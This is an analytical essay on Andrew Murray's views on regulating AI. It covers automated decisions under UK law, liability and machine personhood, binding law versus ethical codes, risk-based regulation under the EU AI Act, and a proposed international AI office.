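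Murray supports a ban on developing fully autonomous weapons, but he thinks the debate at the United Nations has drawn attention away from the semi-autonomous weapons already in use. He wants operators of these weapons to know how the system gathered and processed its data, as well as what it concluded. He also wants armed forces to have a more robust process for authorising attacks, with much more political oversight of the technology they develop and pay for. The first proposal is hard to reconcile with his own view that nobody can fully explain machine learning, and an operator in a live operation has little time to study an explanation. Political oversight looks more promising, because a legislature can demand error rates before deployment, when there is time to examine them.

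By 2026 Murray had extended the argument to the civil courts. He fears a system in which companies with a £200 million contract dispute get human lawyers and judges, while a tenant about to lose her home gets an algorithm's decision with "nominal human supervision". The supervisor would have no incentive to depart from the algorithm. Between 60% and 70% of defendants in housing possession cases already have no lawyer at the hearing, which means few could challenge the decision. This is still a forecast. The pilots he lists in the courts of England and Wales use AI to transcribe hearings, summarise documents and anonymise judgments, not to decide possession cases.

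### UK law after the 2025 Act

In 2020 Murray called the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) the only truly effective legal limit on algorithmic decisions. Article 22, which the UK kept after Brexit, gave people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects. It made exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorised. Murray did not think this was enough, because data protection deals with privacy and does less to address how algorithms present information and affect people's choices.

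The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK. Organisations can now make significant decisions by software alone on almost any lawful basis. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond to and contest it, and give her access to human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Shortly before the Act passed, Summers (2025) warned in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* that it would "quietly water down" an already imperfect backstop.

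The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and it lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count. Suppose a benefits officer confirms 300 automated refusals a day. If her confirmations count as meaningful involvement, the claimants lose the Act's safeguards for automated decisions, although the machine has in effect decided every case. An organisation could then avoid those safeguards by using a person as Murray's biological switch.

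In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling does not bind British courts, but on its reasoning, the involvement of the clerk who told the decorator "computer says no" would not take her case outside Article 22.

### Who pays for the harm

Murray's first answer on liability is conventional: a person who does something harmful on an AI system's strong advice is still the one who acted. That is hard to reconcile with the biological switch, because the young drone officer would then be responsible for a decision that Murray thinks he barely made. Murray sees this difficulty, and told van den Meerssche that the person may not have had the information to judge the risk and that somebody has to decide where responsibility should lie.

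Murray regards who bears responsibility as a political choice. If a self-driving car has an accident, the law could hold the driver, the car's designer or the software's designer responsible, and each option would encourage different behaviour. If AI developers bore all the risk, he expected start-ups to drop out and leave five or six dominant companies, as in pharmaceuticals.

Murray thinks AI is unusual because it is the first product to go on sale that we don't understand. Aspirin is an earlier example, since doctors prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Regulators can approve a medicine based on trials of its effects, even when nobody can fully explain them. The comparison supports Murray's wider point, because it suggests that lawmakers can assign responsibility for machine learning before it becomes transparent.

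Parliament had already made part of the choice. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to prove which line of software failed. This confirms that liability is a matter of policy, and Parliament chose the insurer, which Murray's list had left out. The scheme would be harder to copy for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because its users don't have to carry insurance.

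Liability also affects how developers behave. In *Examining the Landscape of Machine Intelligence Challenges for Lawyers* (2019), Murray quotes the legal scholar Casey, who observed that legal rather than moral codes govern liability for injury. A company may redesign its product to avoid paying damages even if moral arguments would not persuade it to.

### Could a machine be a legal person?

Another option is to make the AI system itself answerable. Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties, and companies have it without having minds. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Murray discussed personhood in *A Conversation with Andrew Murray*, an episode of the podcast Tech me Out. The episode notes list the resolution and describe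 Amazon's Alexa as part of a "new digital underclass".

He had taken up the subject in his inaugural lecture, named after the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The abstract, LSE's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2015), said that concepts of personality and self would have to evolve as artificial intelligence developed. Murray's slides, *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL*, described a "Lawmaker's Dilemma". Recognising machine sentience would mean rewriting the law throughout and might let humans escape responsibility for what their machines did, but refusing to recognise it might create a modern slave and a permanent underclass.

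Murray's tentative solution was a code for both humans and robots, adapted from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Asimov's robots must not injure humans and must obey them. In Murray's version, no self-aware being may injure another, and humans and robots must both obey the law. Robots would also have to identify themselves as robots, and humans as humans. Having robots obey the law instead of people is a large change, because it treats self-aware machines as members of the community rather than its property.

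Murray was blunter in the next few years. In 2017 he told LSE that a common argument against machine rights resembled one made by slave plantation owners. In the essay *When machines become sentient*, first published in LSE's alumni magazine, Murray (2018) accepted that people may treat today's machines as tools. But he thought that once a machine reached human-level intelligence and became sentient and self-aware, continuing to use it as a tool would be no different from treating humans that way.

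*Almost Human* is less sympathetic to AI personhood. It treats AI as a tool, like a pen or a camera, and follows the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's view that copyright law would recognise machines as authors only after other areas of law had recognised them as persons. The fifth edition of Murray's *Information Technology Law* has a section on AI authors but none headed AI personhood. Murray does not set out a full argument against personhood in any of these works, and before 2021 he mostly leaned towards it. His positions are compatible if personhood depends entirely on sentience, which he did not think machines had.

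But the 2018 essay assumes that human-level intelligence and sentience will arrive together. Skill at mathematics does not show whether a system feels anything. SCL's *The Rights of Sentient Machines*, which supports such rights, accepts that asking a program whether it is conscious is not enough. Sentience and liability are also separate questions. The law protects animals from cruelty without letting them own property or making them pay damages, and it could treat a machine the same way. A company can be sued even though it feels nothing.

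The best practical case for personhood is that it could give victims somebody to sue. A system with its own insurance or assets could pay compensation even if nobody could show that its developer or user had been careless. In a July 2025 discussion paper on AI, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered harms for which no existing person might be liable. It raised separate legal personality as a possible but radical answer and did not recommend it.

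However, a developer could avoid liability by giving the new legal person few assets and leaving it to take the blame. Murray noted the same danger in 2015, and compulsory insurance could compensate victims without creating it. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) makes a more fundamental objection. She argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, and stresses that people can manufacture and copy artefacts quickly. For instance, if each copy of a program had a vote, its owner could win an election by renting more computers to run more copies.

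The legal scholar Simon Chesterman is more cautious. In a 2020 article, he accepted that most legal systems could create a new category of person for AI but found the arguments for doing so insufficient. Chesterman (2026) still thinks that existing law can deal with gaps in accountability in the short term, though superintelligence might eventually require a rethink.

In 2017 Murray saw no reason why machines could not learn empathy, intuition and creativity over time, but his 2026 case against machine judges rests partly on their lack of such qualities. If he was right in 2017, that objection may one day no longer hold, and he would have to answer the harder question of whether a sentient machine could sit as a judge or whether justice requires a human being.

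## Binding law, ethics and risk in the regulation of AI

Murray begins his case for binding AI law with how earlier technologies were regulated. In a 2019 paper, he and Julia Black, an LSE colleague who specialises in regulation, found that new technologies had come under legal control in two ways. Some makers need a licence or approval before they can sell a product. Others can sell without one, and the state reacts to any problems that follow.

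Governments regulated radio early because the airwaves could carry only so many stations. Guglielmo Marconi demonstrated it in 1896, states met in Berlin to regulate it in 1906, and the US Congress acted in 1910. The telephone went unregulated for longer. Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876, but nobody saw a need for licences because companies could always lay more copper wire. Americans made 37 calls a day per thousand people in 1895, just after Bell's monopoly ended, and 391 by 1910, when Congress regulated the market. Black and Murray blame that law for the AT&T monopoly. The telephone is therefore an awkward example to use as a warning against delay, since use grew tenfold under competition and the lasting damage came from a bad statute.

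Since the deregulation of the 1980s, they say, states have mostly demanded prior approval for reasons of safety, as with medicines and self-driving cars. AI in general seemed to justify prior approval on grounds of neither scarcity nor safety, because data was not scarce and people described the risks as harms to individuals. The scarcity point has since weakened, because the largest models need advanced chips that are in short supply, and the United States already requires licences to export many of them to China.

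Governments regulated the internet late, and a few platforms ended up controlling it. Black and Murray thought AI in 2019 was at about the stage the internet had reached in 1991 or 1992. They warned that if governments failed to act on AI for another five to ten years, a small number of companies would govern it by private contract within twenty years.

A year later Murray told van den Meerssche that leaving the early internet free was "probably the right decision", but he now thought it had been a mistake not to revisit it around 2005 or 2006. This is a better lesson than "regulate early", though harder to follow, because somebody has to recognise when a decision needs revisiting. For AI, he wanted governments to start discussing new institutions within two years. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well within that period.

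### Six elements of a regulatory system

Black and Murray offered a framework of six elements for anyone designing a regime for regulating AI, but did not design one themselves. The decorator's refused loan can illustrate the six elements, although the example is not theirs.

1. **Goals and values.** A regulator of lenders may want fair treatment, privacy and solvent banks, and these can conflict.
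2. **Individual behaviour.** Clerks may defer to the score, and applicants may learn to game it.
3. **Organisations.** The bank, the credit agency and the regulators all have their own interests, and a regulator needs enough staff, money and authority to deal with the others.
4. **Knowledge.** Regulators must understand the model and also the market in which the bank uses it. Black and Murray attribute the financial crisis largely to a failure to understand how markets really worked.
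5. **Tools.** The law could require a licence, an explanation or compensation, among other things.
6. **Trust and legitimacy.** Enough borrowers and lenders must accept the regulator's authority, and they need ways to hold it to account.

They thought that the AI debate had spent most of its time on goals and values, which it discussed in the language of ethics.

### Ethical codes and legal duties

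By then the UK had created a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the EU had an expert group on AI with four lawyers and seven philosophers or ethicists. The group said that AI should be lawful, but meant only that it should comply with existing laws.

Black and Murray argue that such soft governance, which no court or regulator enforces, cannot replace law. When a company's voluntary commitment conflicts with a legal duty to its business, the legal duty prevails. AI developers also lack what makes self-regulation work in professions such as medicine, namely long-standing norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and a licensing body that can stop people who break the rules from practising. As a precedent, Black and Murray cite the lively debate about computer ethics in the 1980s and 1990s, which died out in the early 2000s when it became clear that ethics was too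 soft to control a valuable industry.

A later example is Google, which promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons and removed that promise from its published principles in February 2025. Legislatures also change laws, but they have to do so in public, and courts keep enforcing the old law until they do.

*Almost Human* also argues that ethical codes are natural law for a positivist age. The comparison has some merit, because the authority of a code that demands fairness rests on fairness being right, not on a parliament having enacted it. But natural law theorists believe that moral principles bind people whether or not they agree to them, whereas a company writes its own code and can delete it, which makes the code look more like positive law without the enforcement.

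Positivism also gives no reason to prefer law. It is a theory of what makes a rule law, not of which rules to make, so a legislature drafting an AI statute still needs moral or political reasons for its contents. Murray has such reasons, since he wants law to reflect society's values. He described this to van den Meerssche as going back to John Austin "without the authority element". But Austin, a nineteenth-century positivist, defined law as the commands of a sovereign, so little of his theory remains without authority. Murray's ethical standard for legislation is sensible, but it does not come from positivism.

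Murray's concession that business has captured much of the law is more damaging, because he added that a law for AI was therefore "probably not going to be any better" than an ethical framework. The best reason to want a law anyway is that outsiders can use it. The Dutch court that struck down SyRI relied on a right to private life that the state could not waive when it became inconvenient. A statute shaped by business may be weak, but it can still give a claimant something to enforce, and voters can replace the people who wrote it. Somebody must also be willing to enforce it, and Murray says that Uber succeeded by failing to comply with regulation.

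### Amazon, Siri and the trouble with risk

Black and Murray say in their 2019 paper that regulation should manage the risks of AI as well as its ethical problems. They sort risks by whether the harm falls on individuals or a whole system, and whether compensation can put it right.

| Kind of harm | When the law steps in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, compensable | Afterwards, through liability | Faulty products |
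| Individual, but serious enough for precaution | Before sale, through authorisation | Financial services |
| Individual, beyond compensation | Before sale, through licensing, and then by monitoring | Medicines |
| Systemic, compensable | Both before and after the harm | Payment systems |
| Systemic, beyond compensation | From development onwards, usually with tight restrictions | Nuclear power |

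The European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 also proposed to regulate by risk. An AI application would have counted as high-risk if it belonged to a risky sector, such as health care or transport, and its use was likely to cause significant harm. A few uses, including recruitment, would have counted as high-risk in any sector. Developers of other applications could have applied for a voluntary quality label.

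Murray attacked this approach in *Almost Human*. He argued that nobody in the 1990s would have identified Amazon as risky, because it was then an online bookshop. He also saw the danger as AI's effect on people's choices, so Siri, Apple's voice assistant, may matter as much as a system the law labels high-risk.

Much of the apparent conflict with the 2019 paper disappears if "risk" includes systemic risk. Black and Murray had already complained that governments looked at the internet one harm at a time and missed everyone's dependence on a few platforms. A single restaurant suggestion from Siri does almost no harm, but an assistant that chooses restaurants, news and doctors for hundreds of millions of people could change which businesses survive and what voters know. The 2019 scheme allows for that kind of effect, unlike the White Paper's test.

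Focusing on systemic risk doesn't solve the Amazon problem, because anyone listing systemic risks in 1995 would have left Amazon out as well. A legislature can avoid guessing by tying duties to size, so that a company takes them on once it grows large enough. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 does this for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Amazon's shop is one of them, and the company lost a court challenge to that status in November 2025. A size threshold also fits Murray's view that the internet needed freedom early on and rules later.

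It is also hard to decide what the law should do about a systemic risk. Black and Murray discuss a proposal by Chris Reed, Murray's co-author on cyberspace, for cases where the harm is systemic, compensation cannot repair it, and society gains no clear benefit. In those cases, the law would permit only systems whose reasoning developers can explain in advance. Modern assistants run on neural networks, which fail that test. If lost agency is a harm of this kind, Reed's rule would ban the assistants unless they clearly benefit society. Murray does not want a ban, since he is content for people to delegate choices knowingly under proper regulation. He needs a less strict rule, such as a duty to show what an assistant left out or to let users change how it selects.

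Regulators also have to decide where to focus their inspections. A faulty system that refuses someone asylum can ruin that person's life immediately, while there is still little evidence that assistants such as Siri weaken agency across a society. These assistants may need rules, but not the same ones as asylum systems.

### The EU AI Act against his objections

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but Murray does not appear to have published an assessment of it. His LSE publications page, *Andrew Murray*, lists no title about the Act. The 2023 edition of his textbook has a section on algorithmic regulation but no heading for the Act, which was still a draft, and the slides for his 2026 lecture do not mention it.

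If Murray has published a view on the AI Act, it is most likely in his 2026 chapter "Tech law: local and global governance", in the *Cambridge Handbook of the Governance of Technology*. The bookseller Wildy lists the chapter in a part called "Discontent with Law's Governance". Its abstract describes the overlapping claims of local and global lawmakers online, with the EU as an example of a decentred source of authority. It also describes the digital environment as having opened a "right to roam", a phrase usually applied to walking across private land. The abstract does not discuss the AI Act, so any comparison between the Act and his objections is an inference from his older work.

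The Act goes further towards his position than the White Paper did. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban comes close to Raz's condition of freedom from manipulation, but it applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that offers three restaurants out of three hundred, without disclosing that it has narrowed the choice, would fall well short of that threshold.

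Since August 2025 the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document each model and publish a summary of its training data, whether or not anyone uses it for a high-risk purpose. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice for these developers lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks to examine.

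This is the closest EU law has come to the 2019 paper, but the threshold measures the wrong thing for Murray's purposes, since computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, not to how many people's choices it shapes. A fairly crude news feed with 200 million users would fall below the threshold. The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap by requiring the largest platforms to assess their effects on elections and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling.

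The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Oddly, the provisions nearest to Murray's concerns came into effect first, and the risk categories he criticised do not yet apply.

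A different criticism of the Act supports his worries about soft governance. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter written after its adoption, argues that many key provisions delegate regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress. For most high-risk uses, providers will assess their own compliance. They can be fined for breaching this binding duty, but in daily practice it may feel much like a voluntary code.

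The proposed AI Liability Directive, a companion to the EU's AI Act, would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. When the European Commission planned to withdraw it in February 2025, Murray wrote on the social network Bluesky that the decision was "no great surprise" and compared the directive to the dead parrot in the Monty Python sketch.

### Britain's guidance and its Online Safety Act

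The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. A 2023 White Paper asked existing regulators to apply five non-statutory principles. Black and Murray had accepted that a medicines regulator, for example, should write the rules for AI in medicine. But they warned that leaving everything to existing regimes would produce a patchwork with gaps and overlaps, and that regulators often lacked the skills to judge AI.

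When the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, Murray wrote that he had expected such a plan from ministers seeking savings and growth, and repeated his warning that using AI in public services without guardrails was dangerous. Courts in England and Wales also rely on guidance. In his 2026 lecture, Murray lists the October 2025 edition of the judges' AI guidance and UNESCO's ethical guidelines for courts as signs of momentum behind automation. On that view, non-binding rules may promote automation instead of limiting it.

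Murray's reaction to the Online Safety Act 2023 complicates his case for binding law. The Act created duties of care like the one recommended by the House of Lords committee he had advised. In December 2024 a long-running London cycling forum announced that it would close because its administrator could not cope with the new rules. Murray joked that Britain would be safe from discussions of fixed-gear cycling. He also reposted a warning that if legislators treat everyone as big tech, they will end up with only big tech. He saw the same danger in making AI developers bear all the liability, and it is a good argument for grading duties by size or risk.

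### An international office for AI

Murray wanted both domestic regulators and an international body. In *Almost Human* he proposed an International Office for AI. In the interview with van den Meerssche, his model was the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telecoms standards. Without a global standard-setter, he expected the United States and China to compete for the market and each to choose rules that suited its own industry.

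Taylor Woodcock, a researcher writing for the Asser Institute (2021), replied that Murray should first show that existing international law falls short. Woodcock asks, for instance, whether the laws of war already presume a certain level of human agency, which a commander would lack if an algorithm had filtered his choices. If they do, some of the drone strikes Murray discusses may already be unlawful, and the problem is a lack of enforcement. This objection is fair for weapons but has less force for news feeds and voice assistants, which have no comparable body of international rules.

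The ITU also had an advantage that an AI office would lack, because countries that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other's signals and so both gain from an agreement. A country that weakens its AI rules, however, may attract more companies. The 2019 paper offers a more promising model, the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created after the financial crisis. The board sets principles, countries turn them into regional and national rules, and the board monitors the results. Its principles are not legally binding, so one of Murray's best precedents for international AI law is itself soft governance, although it is backed by monitoring and national law.

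Murray told van den Meerssche that letting the EU set the standard for AI regulation, as it did for data protection, would be "quite colonial". He worried in particular about telling African countries that Europe knew best, and wanted China to take part without feeling coerced. The law firm Linklaters notes that the AI Act binds overseas businesses that market or deploy AI in the EU. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, expects the Act to be influential abroad, though perhaps less so than the GDPR.

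Murray's worry is a version of the argument from consent that Johnson and Post made in 1996, since a developer in Nairobi cannot vote for the EU's lawmakers. The EU can reply that it regulates only what reaches its own market, as every state does, but that reply is weaker when a company applies the European rules everywhere to save money. Ethical codes raise the same problem. *Concluding Remarks*, the last chapter of a Cambridge handbook on AI, points out that most of them come from the United States and Europe, which together have less than a fifth of the world's population.

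A global office issuing rules from above is in tension with symbiotic regulation, in which those affected help to shape the rules. Leiser and Murray had argued that the internet undermines a state's traditional authority to regulate within its borders, but moving the rule-maker to Geneva doesn't bring it closer to the people it governs. The two ideas are compatible if the office sets minimum standards and countries adapt them, report the results and can get the standards changed. Users and smaller countries would need a real part in that process, or the largest companies and states would supply most of the feedback.

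In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither can issue binding standards. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, which bears out Murray's fear that political differences might prevent a truly international effort. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does bind the states that ratify it, and countries outside Europe can join, but each state has some freedom over how to apply it to private companies.
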